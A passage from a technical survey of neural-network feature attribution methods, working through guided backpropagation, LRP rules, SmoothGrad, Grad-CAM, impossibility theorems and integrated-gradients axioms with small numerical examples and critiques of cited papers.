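| DeconvNet | s > 0 | (3, −3) | (3, −3) |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and s > 0 | (3, −3) | (0, 0) |

At (2, 1), guided backpropagation gives the gradient of 3h₁ alone. Multiplying this gradient by the input gives scores of 6 and −3, which add up to 3, but f is −1. At (1, 2), guided backpropagation gives zero for both features, although f is −5 and both features affect it.

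The discarded signals also carry information about the class. Suppose a second class has the logit h₁ − 2h₂. Its gradient at (2, 1) is (−1, −5), so increasing x₁ raises the first class's logit and lowers the second's. Guided backpropagation gives (3, −3) for one class and (1, −1) for the other, which produce the same heatmap after rescaling.

In a linear model without ReLUs, all three methods give the gradient. But a network can compute a linear function with ReLUs, for example −x as ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x). At x = 2 the gradient is −1 but guided backpropagation gives 0, so the method lacks implementation invariance. Its results also depend on which ReLUs the program applies the rule to. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tests one version that applies the rule to every ReLU and one that applies it only to those in convolutional layers.

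### Partial recovery of the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, argue that guided backpropagation's maps look good because the method partly reconstructs the image. They begin with an untrained network with one convolutional layer of N filters, followed by a ReLU and a linear layer. All the weights are random, with mean zero and standard deviation c.

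Consider one image patch y. A filter w responds to it if wᵀy is positive, and the linear layer gives that response a weight v. Guided backpropagation adds up the filters that respond, counting only those with a positive v. The parts of these filters at right angles to y point in random directions and average out. The part along y is positive in every filter that responds, so it remains. For many filters, the average of w over all filters, with zero for those that do not respond, approaches

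c/√(2π) · y/‖y‖,

which is the patch itself at a standard length. Laying these patches side by side gives roughly the input image, whichever class the calculation started from. (Because every patch comes back at the same length, the contrast between strong and faint patches is lost, so the recovery is not exact.)

Without max-pooling, both masks are needed to recover the image. The gradient keeps the negative weights v, so the average is zero and only noise remains. DeconvNet keeps the filters that do not respond, so the filters average to zero. With max-pooling, DeconvNet also recovers the image, because the largest value in a pooling window usually comes from a filter that responds.

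Small filters also make the image easier to recover. Nie and colleagues estimate that a layer whose filters cover 3 by 3 pixels in three colours needs at most on the order of 1,000 filters for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected layer, each unit sees the entire image, so recovery needs far more units. In their experiments, a fully connected layer with 70,000 hidden units, applied to an image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, gave a worse picture than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

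The argument is less rigorous for trained networks. Trained filters ignore some patches, such as those without edges, so the picture is only a partial copy of the input. Nie and colleagues explain why the picture does not depend on the class by noting that two units in the first fully connected layer of the classifier VGG-16 have nearly the same distribution of weights. But units with the same distribution of weights can still respond to different patterns.

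The experiments on trained networks are more convincing. Nie and colleagues computed heatmaps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the distance between the two heatmaps. In VGG-16, the distance was much larger for saliency maps than for DeconvNet or guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The saliency map changed considerably, while the other two heatmaps stayed almost the same.

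These results count against DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, but they are weaker evidence for saliency maps. The distance between saliency maps was also large in a VGG-16 with random weights, which had not been trained to distinguish classes, so a large distance between two noisy maps does not show that either is informative.

### LRP rules that pass only positive relevance

Some LRP rules discard negative contributions instead of negative signals. The most common is the z⁺ rule:

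rᵢ = Σⱼ [(wⱼᵢxᵢ)⁺ / Σₖ (wⱼₖxₖ)⁺] · rⱼ,

where (a)⁺ is a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. It also goes by the name LRP-α1β0, and the methods Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop use it too. For the original output 3h₁ + h₂ at (2, 1), the hidden units have relevances 3 and 4. The rule gives all of the 3 to x₁, because x₂ contributes negatively to h₁, and it divides the 4 equally. The scores are (5, 2), where gradient × input gives (8, −1).

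Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a more serious problem in deep networks. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and every such multiplication makes different starting points more alike. Suppose that each layer has two units and passes back fractions of 0.7 and 0.3 of the first unit's relevance, and 0.4 and 0.6 of the second's. Two classes that start from opposite units soon end up with nearly the same scores:

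| Layers passed | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

The difference shrinks by a factor of 0.3 per layer. Negative fractions can prevent this. If the first unit's fractions are 2 and −1 and the second's are −1 and 2, each layer still conserves the total, but after three layers the scores are (14, −13) and (−13, 14).

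Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of nonnegative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. Such a matrix turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the choice of class can change only the strength or sign of the heatmap. The proof assumes an infinite sequence of matrices that converges to a limit with no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. Real networks have finitely many layers, so the theorem explains why the product tends toward rank one, but measurements are needed to show how close it gets. Convolutions slow the convergence because they mix only nearby positions. A 1 by 1 convolution doesn't mix positions at all, so the scores become alike only within each position.

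To measure the effect, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a late layer with different random vectors, passed each one back through the network, and computed the cosine similarity of the results at each earlier layer. A value of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Perfect convergence could also give −1, since the random numbers can reverse the sign. The researchers used 200 images for each of three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer classifier of small photographs.

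The basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT did not converge. The other modified rules reached similarities of at least 0.99, except that on VGG-16 an LRP variant that weights negative contributions heavily converged less strongly. For the z⁺ rule, the median similarity on the six-layer network was above 0.999999. Sixt and colleagues also compared the heatmaps for the correct class and a random class, using an image similarity index that is 1 for identical pictures. The index was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. The converging methods therefore also fail the randomisation test when it changes only the last layers.

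The version of DeepLIFT that Sixt and colleagues tested tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each affect the other in linear layers. When they removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the missing negative terms cause the convergence.

Methods that don't change the backward rule avoid this problem. They include SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, and methods such as occlusion that use only the network's outputs. The basic LRP rule also avoids the problem because its result equals gradient × input in ReLU networks.

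Combining rules only partly solves the problem. A common combination uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and a mostly positive rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, its heatmaps changed when the last layers were changed, but mainly by becoming stronger in some regions and weaker in others, and the fine detail stayed the same. The same risk applies to the ResNet rules of Otsuki and colleagues, which count only positive weights in most layers.

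Sixt and colleagues suggest that the problem went unnoticed because most test photographs show a single object. It may also be harmless in some applications. For example, a heatmap that ignores the last layers can still mark the right places in a brain scan if small local features are enough to detect the disease and no part of the image is evidence for another class.

### SmoothGrad

The gradient of an image classifier can change abruptly between images that look the same. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, plotted one pixel's partial derivatives while slowly adding a tiny amount of noise to a photograph. The derivatives fluctuated strongly, although the network classified every version correctly. The researchers therefore proposed averaging the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

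(1/n) Σₘ ∇S(x + εₘ),

where each εₘ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

For large n, SmoothGrad's average approaches the gradient of a smoothed function, the average of S over the noise, because the order of averaging and differentiating can be swapped. SmoothGrad therefore describes the original network only approximately. If the model is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere and the noise has no effect. As σ goes to zero, the result approaches the plain gradient wherever the gradient is continuous.

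For a single ReLU, the smoothed slope is Φ(x/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At x = −0.5 the ReLU is inactive and its gradient is 0. With σ = 1, about 31 per cent of the noisy copies are positive, so SmoothGrad gives 0.31. This falls to 0.16 at σ = 0.5 and practically to zero at σ = 0.1. For the two-unit network with output 3h₁ + h₂ at (2, 1), noise with σ = 1 changes the gradient from (4, −1) to (3.24, −0.35). Multiplying the smoothed gradient by the input gives scores that add up to 6.13 instead of 7, so completeness fails even without biases.

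Some versions of SmoothGrad take absolute values or squares before averaging. *BayesGrad* (2018), for example, defines SmoothGrad as an average of gradient magnitudes, whereas the formula of Smilkov and colleagues averages signed gradients. The unsigned averages are not the gradient of the smoothed function, and without noise they equal the absolute value or square of each derivative. For |x|, the slope is −1 or 1 everywhere except at zero, so the average absolute slope and the average squared slope are always 1. At x = 0.5 with σ = 1, the signed average is only 0.38, because the noise often moves the input across zero and the slopes partly cancel.

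Smilkov and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They recommend noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's heatmaps looked more coherent than those of the plain gradient and integrated gradients. They compared the heatmaps only by eye, and they concede that the noise in ordinary gradients may accurately reflect how the network works. The question is still open, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which uses SmoothGrad, repeats the same reservation.

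### Slow and fast variation

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) uses frequencies to explain both the noise in gradients and the effect of SmoothGrad. Frequency here means how rapidly the output rises and falls as one pixel's value changes, not patterns across the image. Differentiation amplifies high frequencies, while averaging over noise removes them. A heatmap made with both steps therefore shows mainly an intermediate band of frequencies, and the noise level determines which band.

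Take the function

f = sin(x₁) + 0.1 sin(50x₂)

at the input (0, 0). The first feature can change the output by up to 1 and the second by at most 0.1, yet the gradient is (1, 5). Averaging over noise multiplies the slope of sin(kx) by e raised to the power −k²σ²/2. With σ = 0.1 the scores are about (0.995, 0.00002), so the order reverses. With σ = 2 the first score also drops, to 0.14. For sine waves of equal height, the one with k = 1/σ gets the highest score.

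Mehrpanah and colleagues prefer to average squared gradients because signed ones can cancel, as they did for |x|. Squaring prevents this cancellation, so squared gradients also keep the fast ripple that SmoothGrad removes. In the example with σ = 0.1, the average squared slopes are 0.99 and 12.5, and more noise does not reduce the second value. Mehrpanah and colleagues' formula for squared gradients contains the same kind of filter against fast variation, so it cannot be right in general.

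Mehrpanah and colleagues' warning that the ranking can depend on the noise level still holds for squared gradients. For f = 2 · ReLU(x₁) + x₂ at x₁ = −0.5, the plain gradient is (0, 1), so x₂ ranks first. With noise level σ = 1, the average squared slope is 1.23 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so x₁ ranks first. To avoid an arbitrary choice, they propose using the noise level at which the filter best matches the network's own frequencies. They derive this rule using the doubtful formula, so it needs support from experiments.

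### Grad-CAM and class activation mapping

Class activation mapping, or CAM, works on the last convolutional layer. This layer consists of feature maps, each of which records how strongly one filter responds at every position. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) introduces the method for networks that average each feature map over all positions and then apply a single linear layer. If Aₖ(u) is the value of feature map k at position u and wₖ is its weight for the class, the heatmap is

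CAM(u) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(u).

Its average over all positions is the logit, apart from the bias of the linear layer.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) extends CAM to other networks by computing the weights from gradients. It averages the derivatives ∂S/∂Aₖ(u) over all positions u to get one weight αₖ for each feature map Aₖ. It then sums αₖAₖ(u) over the maps and sets negative totals to zero.

In the architecture that CAM requires, the derivative is wₖ/Z at each of the Z positions, so the average αₖ is also wₖ/Z. Before it removes negative values, Grad-CAM therefore equals CAM divided by Z. It also equals gradient × activation at that layer, summed over the feature maps. This applies to ResNet-50, which ends with global average pooling and a single fully connected layer, but not to VGG-16, which has several fully connected layers.

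Grad-CAM averages the derivative over positions, so it can highlight the wrong place when the derivative varies between them. Suppose a single feature map has values h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 4 at two positions, and the output is 3h₁ − h₂. The derivatives are 3 and −1, which average to 1, so Grad-CAM gives (1, 4). The second position gets the highest score even though it lowers the output by 4. Multiplying each activation by its own derivative gives (3, −4), which adds up to the output of −1.

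Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose this second calculation and call it HiResCAM. They prove that if the network ends in a single fully connected layer, the scores at the last convolutional layer are the terms, apart from the bias, that the network adds up to compute the logit. On natural photographs, they found that Grad-CAM often marked larger and rounder areas, which can look more like a whole object than the areas the network used.

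In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) found that Grad-CAM heatmaps depend less on the class at layers closer to the input. They argue that the remaining class information lies in how the gradient varies between positions, which Grad-CAM averages away.

Even where Grad-CAM equals gradient × activation, it scores positions in a hidden layer, not pixels. The last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has only 7 by 7 positions for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so software has to enlarge the heatmap 32 times in each direction to cover the image. This assumes that each position represents the square of 32 by 32 pixels beneath it, although its value also depends on pixels well outside that square.

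## Fixing the question before comparing methods

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. Disagreement is evidence against a method only if both heatmaps were computed for the same output and intended use, with the same baseline and treatment of signs. A difference in any of these can reverse a ranking even when every calculation is correct.

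### Logits, probabilities and differences

Suppose a two-class classifier has logits S₁ = 2x₁ and S₂ = x₂, and we add 5x₂ to both. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so they stay the same for every input. But the gradient of S₁ changes from (2, 0) to (2, 5), while the gradient of S₁ − S₂ stays at (2, −1). The table gives the results at (1, 3), where class 1 has a probability of 0.27.

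| Explained output | Gradient before | Gradient after | Effect of removing x₂ before | Effect of removing x₂ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | (2, 0) | (2, 5) | 0 | −15 |
| S₁ − S₂ | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | +3 | +3 |
| Probability of class 1 | (0.39, −0.20) | (0.39, −0.20) | +0.61 | +0.61 |

In both classifiers, x₂ counts against class 1, because removing it raises the probability of class 1 from 0.27 to 0.88. Judged by S₁ alone, however, x₂ appears irrelevant to class 1 in the original classifier and strongly supportive of it in the new one.

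Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make this point for any function g(x) added to all the logits. They conclude that a single logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own, which goes slightly too far, since the gradient correctly describes that network's logit. But the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine g. Also, most people who ask for an explanation want to know why the classifier chose one class over another.

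The difference between two logits addresses that question directly. With many classes, subtracting the average logit also removes g, and Shrikumar and colleagues do this by adjusting the last layer. The probability works too, but its gradient nearly vanishes when the classifier is very confident. A two-class network with a single logit avoids the problem because that logit already serves as the difference.

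Logit gradients often look like the object in the picture, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also describe how likely an image is. Treating exp(Sᵢ(x)), suitably scaled, as the joint probability density of image x and class i gives the usual softmax probabilities. The gradient of Sᵢ is then the gradient of the log density of images in class i. They hypothesise that gradients look meaningful when this implied density is close to the real one.

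To test this, they trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training term, called score matching, that pulls the implied density towards the data, another had a term that pushes it away, and a third had a penalty on large gradients. They then generated images by following each network's logit gradients from random inputs, and measured how often a separately trained classifier recognised the intended class.

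| Training | Accuracy (%) | Generated images recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Pushed away from the data | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60 | 80.07 |
| Score matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |

They also set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's mean value and measured accuracy. Accuracy fell least for the networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty and most for the network pushed away from the data. The order was the same when they used each network's gradients to choose the pixels but tested the ordinary network on the resulting images.

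These results fit the hypothesis but don't isolate the cause. Score matching also penalises large gradients, so smoother functions might explain the improvement just as well as a better density. The gradients of two other networks also identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did, so a good result on this test doesn't show that a heatmap describes the network being tested.

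Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that tests of this kind measure the change in probability or accuracy instead of the change in a logit. In the example above, a logit test would give different results for two classifiers that make the same predictions, because removing x₂ lowers S₁ by 15 in one and leaves it unchanged in the other.

### Baseline, sign and use

Changing the baseline alone can change the scores, as in the earlier examples. Sarpong and Commey add the case of f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where integrated gradients correctly gives (1/2, 1/2) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0).

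The ranking of features also depends on how signs are treated. For S₁ − S₂ at (1, 3), gradient × input gives (2, −3), so x₂ ranks first by absolute value and last by signed value. Setting negative scores to zero, as Grad-CAM does, removes x₂ from the heatmap.

Whether the sign or the size of an attribution matters depends on the use. Someone checking whether a classifier relies on a watermark in X-rays needs the size, because reliance in either direction is a fault. A loan applicant who wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature needs the sign of the slope, rather than the sign of the share.

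### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight methods all approximate the network f near an input x₀ by a linear function g. Each method chooses the g that minimises an average loss,

g* = arg min E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)],

where ξ is a random change to the input. The methods differ only in the distribution of ξ, which defines the neighbourhood, and in the loss ℓ.

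LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on copies of the input with some features removed. C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to the copies instead of removing features. KernelSHAP removes features, as LIME does, but weights the copies so that the fitted coefficients are Shapley values.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Gaussian noise that shrinks to zero | Gradients |
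| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Gradient × input | The end of the line from zero to the input | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | The whole line from zero to the input | Gradients |
| LIME | Random sets of features removed, exponential weights | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random sets of features removed, Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature removed at a time | Outputs |

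The results for the gradient methods follow from a basic fact about squared error: the best constant approximation to a varying quantity is its average. The slopes of a linear function are constant, so matching gradients under Gaussian noise gives the average gradient, which is SmoothGrad. Matching them along the line from zero gives the average gradient on that line, and multiplying it by the input gives integrated gradients. (The paper's table lists a single scaling factor ξ for this line. Matching only the derivative with respect to that factor would determine the sum of the scores but not the individual scores, so the matching has to be done feature by feature.)

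The two-unit network with a bias of −0.5 shows how much the neighbourhood matters. At (2, 1), the gradient is (4, −1), integrated gradients corresponds to slopes of (2.5, 0.5), and occlusion to slopes of (1.75, −1). Each set of slopes predicts how f will change:

| Change from (2, 1) | Actual | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ rises by 0.1 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.25 | +0.18 |
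| Both features fall to 0 | −5.5 | −7 | −5.5 | −2.5 |
| Only x₁ falls to 0 | −3.5 | −8 | −5 | −3.5 |

Every method is exact for the change it was built for and wrong for the other two.

Han and colleagues generalise this in a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the error that the best linear function makes at its worst input. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another on which its largest error is at least d. By the definition of d, every linear function has an error of at least d at some input, so its largest error on any neighbourhood containing that input is also at least d.

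The theorem shows that no method is best everywhere, but it has little bearing on the neighbourhoods that matter in practice, because the bad input may never occur. If f is linear, d is zero and the theorem rules nothing out. Han and colleagues use this case to check whether some setting of a method's noise recovers the network exactly, as it should.

The framework leaves out DeconvNet, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, FullGrad and DeepLIFT. Their scores may still match a local approximation on some networks, as DeepLIFT's do on ReLU networks without biases.

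### What complete and linear scores cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether a user can infer from a feature's score how the output would change if that feature moved by up to δ. Their main theorem has four premises:

- The method is complete. If the baseline is a distribution of inputs, their average output replaces the output at a single baseline.
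- The method is linear, in a specific sense. If the model is a sum of separate functions, f(x) = Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ), then feature j gets the score that it would get from fⱼ alone.
- The baseline has some weight outside the interval from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ. A black image, for example, is usually far enough from the pixel values of interest.
- The class of possible models is rich. It contains models that behave in any way under consideration inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

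Integrated gradients and Shapley-based scores are both complete and linear. In a sum of separate functions, the two properties force feature j's score to be fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the value or average of fⱼ at the baseline. The score therefore depends on the function's values at the two ends, not on its slope at the input. Four functions of a single feature, at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, show the consequences:

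| Function | Score | Slope at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2x − 3 · ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | −1 |
| 2 − 1.5x + 2 · ReLU(x − 1) | −1 | 0.5 |
| x − 2 · ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | −1 |

Two of the functions have a score of 1 but slopes of opposite sign. Two are identical above x = 1 but have opposite scores. The last function has a score of zero even though x affects its output.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any local behaviour and any number, some model in the class has that behaviour and receives that number as its score. Two models can therefore behave differently and receive the same score. Suppose a user must decide from the score whether the output rises or falls with the feature. The user's success rates on the least favourable rising model and the least favourable falling model add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The same limit applies to deciding whether the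 output reacts to the feature at all.

Bilodeau and colleagues quote an analysis of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Even a value of zero does not justify that inference without further assumptions about the model.

The theorem concerns the worst model in a large class, so it does not show that the scores are useless for typical networks. It also doesn't apply to smaller classes. For example, in a ReLU network without biases, integrated gradients with a zero baseline equals gradient × input, so dividing a feature's score by its value gives the exact slope whenever that value is non-zero.

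To show that failures aren't confined to rare models, Bilodeau and colleagues consider f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a follows a standard normal distribution. They state that at x = 1 the score and the slope have different signs with probability between 0.25 and 0.5 if the baseline average of xⁿ lies between 1/2 and 1. This condition is not sufficient, because with n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, the signs differ only about 2 per cent of the time. The result holds if the baseline values also average zero.

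They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded how the output changed. Shapley-based scores and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The input gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

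Integrated gradients may have done poorly partly because of how the experiment used the scores. It predicted that raising a feature would raise the output if the feature's score exceeded a threshold. But in a linear model with slope w, the score is w(x − x′), which has the wrong sign whenever x is below the baseline x′. In the tabular data, the zero baseline was the average, so many values were below it. A baseline of minimum values avoids this problem and generally did better. The experiment is a fair test of how people often read the scores, but it underestimates the information in them. This doesn't affect the theorem, because x is always above the baseline in the table above.

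The input gradient has an advantage for small changes. All four functions in the table are straight between x = 1 and x = 3, so their slopes give the right answer for any change smaller than 1. Bilodeau and colleagues state more generally that the gradient always succeeds within a small enough radius. But a function may be flat at x and steep just beside it, so a single radius works for a whole class of models only if their slopes can't change too abruptly.

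Gradients can also mislead when attributions don't, because a small, rapid ripple in a function can change its gradient a lot. For example, adding 0.001 · sin(10,000x) to a function of x changes its derivative by up to 10, but changes its integrated gradients score, with a zero baseline, by at most 0.001. This example is modelled on one by Srinivas and Fleuret.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for local explanations in general. It argues that they reveal nothing tangible about a complex model unless the developer also guarantees that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. This is too strong for the exact gradient, which gives the slope at one point, but the paper is right that the slope alone guarantees nothing over any wider range.

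*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds the difficulty in much simpler functions, with just one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups instead of single features. For example, removing x₁, x₂ or both from the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) lowers the output by 1 each time. Separate scores would have to be 1 for each feature, which would add up to a drop of 2 when both are removed. A single score of 1 for the pair fits all three effects.

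### Testing the use directly

A user with a concrete question can often skip attribution. To find out how the model's output would change if an applicant's income were 1,000 dollars higher, the user only needs to run the model once with the new income.

Checking a whole range takes more runs, and a guarantee requires a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose that the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, and that somewhere between x and x + δ it differs from its present value by at least ε. It must then differ from that value on a stretch at least ε/L long, so a random point in the range reveals a difference with a probability of at least ε/(Lδ). After n random points, the probability of having found one is at least

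1 − (1 − ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, eleven runs find a difference more than 91 per cent of the time. If the output is constant over the range, the test never reports a difference. (The corresponding formula of Bilodeau and colleagues has 2ε in place of ε, which fails if the output changes only at the far end of the range.)

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a ten-pixel watermark requires about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90 per cent. That is feasible for checking one suspected fault, but not for searching every group of pixels in a photograph. Heatmaps are still useful for finding candidates to test, even if their scores are not exact contributions.

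### Do axioms single out integrated gradients?

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an experimental test that separated an attribution method's errors from the model's errors or from the effects of unnatural inputs. To justify integrated gradients, they first claimed that only methods that add up gradients along paths satisfy four axioms: completeness, implementation invariance, linearity, and a zero score for any feature that the function ignores. (Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their scores.) They then claimed that the straight line is the only path that treats symmetric features equally. Both claims turned out to need further conditions.

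*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) traces the error to results borrowed from cost-sharing theory, which deals with a different class of functions than neural networks. Doubling the integrated gradients scores and subtracting the Shapley values gives a simple counterexample to the first step. The result satisfies all four axioms. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), the integrated gradients scores are (1, 0) and the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2), so the result is (1.5, −0.5). But increasing x₂ never lowers the minimum, so no path that moves steadily from zero to the input could give x₂ a negative score.

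*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* repairs the claim with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no score may be negative if moving the features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. The remaining methods, which include integrated gradients and the Shapley values, are averages over paths on which no feature moves backwards.

Integrated gradients is not the only path method that satisfies symmetry, because the axiom applies only when the two features have equal values and equal baselines. Suppose a path starts at zero and moves each positive feature as xᵢ · α^(xᵢ), where α runs from 0 to 1. Features with equal values move together, so the path satisfies the axiom. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 2), this path gives attributions of (2/3, 4/3), whereas integrated gradients gives (1, 1).

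The shape of this path depends on the units of the features, so requiring scores to be independent of units excludes it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* proves that adding this requirement leaves the straight line as the only single path.

The paper also proves uniqueness without assuming a single path. One version adds the proportionality axiom, which requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the function depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives (16, 48), in the ratio 1 to 3, while the Shapley values are (19, 45). Proportionality is convincing if both features are dollars paid into the same fund, but less obviously desirable if the model adds two scaled laboratory measurements. The paper concedes that the axiom fits cost sharing better than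 machine learning.

Integrated gradients is therefore unique only relative to axioms that a user may not want. According to the paper itself, a single best attribution method is unlikely. The impossibility theorem still applies to integrated gradients, because two of the axioms, completeness and linearity, are the properties that the theorem requires.

### Unifications and reporting checklists in 2026

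Fanale (2026), in *GRALIS*, proposes a common form for attribution methods, in which each feature's score is a weighted integral of its marginal contributions:

φᵢ = ∫ w(q) · Δᵢ(q) dμ(q).

Here q can be a set of present features, a point on a path or both. Fanale uses the Riesz representation theorem, a standard result about linear functionals, to show that every additive, linear and continuous attribution has a unique representation of this kind once the space of q is chosen. The class includes integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME, but not standard Grad-CAM, because setting negative totals to zero is not linear.

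This common form is useful for organizing the methods, but it doesn't help choose between them, because the weights w can encode almost any preference and can differ from feature to feature. Fanale says that this description coincides with the one in the earlier work on averages over paths where both apply.

The paper also introduces a new method that combines Shapley weights with gradient paths. Under the paper's assumptions, its scores for a pure interaction among d features add up to only 1/d of the correct total. For example, the scores for the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3) would add up to 3 instead of 6. Fanale gives an exact formula for this shortfall, but integrated gradients has no such shortfall. The experiments are preliminary and cover one network on 1,187 images of breast tissue.

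Sarpong and Commey respond to the variety of methods with a ten-item reporting checklist instead of a new method. They organise their survey around five choices: how to represent a feature's absence, which baseline to use, which path to follow, how to perturb the input, and which quantity to conserve in a backward pass. The examples above are consistent with their central claim that every attribution depends on such assumptions and that researchers should report them.

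The impossibility theorem concerns what users can infer from the scores of integrated gradients, a method that satisfies both completeness and linearity. The survey wrongly summarises the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The survey's statement of the 2017 uniqueness result also omits non-decreasing positivity and independence from units.

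The five choices do not include which output is being explained, which the survey's notation fixes as the logit of the target class. Two researchers could therefore agree on all five and still get opposite signs for x₂ in the softmax example. For that example, an adequate report would state that the scores explain S₁ − S₂ relative to the baseline (0, 0), keep their signs, and are meant to show which features favoured class 1 over class 2. For a deep network, the report should also give the settings that changed the scores in earlier examples, such as the number of integration points, the size of ε in LRP and the treatment of normalisation layers.

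## Tests that remove features

A removal test checks attribution scores by deleting or replacing features according to their scores and recording how the network's output changes. Occlusion removes one feature at a time, while the following tests remove many at once.

| Test | What it replaces | Replacement | Measurement | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping, most relevant first | Highest-scoring pixels | A fixed or random colour | Fall in the class probability | Large fall |
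| Pixel flipping, least relevant first | Lowest-scoring pixels | The same | The same | Small fall |
| Deletion | Highest-scoring regions | A baseline image | Average output | Low |
| Insertion | All but the highest-scoring regions | A baseline image | Average output | High |
| Sensitivity-n | Random sets of n features | Zero | Correlation between summed scores and the fall in output | Close to 1 |
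| Remove and retrain | Highest-scoring pixels in all training and test images | The average colour | Accuracy of newly trained networks | Low |

### Pixel flipping, deletion and insertion

Bach and colleagues began with black-and-white images, where a pixel can simply be flipped. For colour images, researchers have to choose a replacement colour. The program sorts the pixels by score, replaces them one after another, and runs the network after each step. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give the usual summary of the resulting curve, the area over the perturbation curve:

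AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], averaged over the images.

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, L is the number of replacements, and f is the probability of the predicted class.

The same formula works for the two-unit network without biases at (2, 1), with the raw output in place of a probability. Setting x₁ and then x₂ to zero changes the output from 7 to 2 to 0, so the score is (5 + 7)/3 = 4. In the opposite order, the output goes from 7 to 8 to 0, and the score is (−1 + 7)/3 = 2. Any method that ranks x₁ first therefore scores higher on this test.

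Deletion and insertion, the tests used earlier on ResNets, average the output itself. In the example, starting from zero and restoring x₁ and then x₂ gives outputs of 0, 8 and 7. Deleting x₂ and then x₁ gives the same outputs in reverse order. If both tests use the same replacement for removed features, insertion is the same experiment as deleting the least relevant features first.

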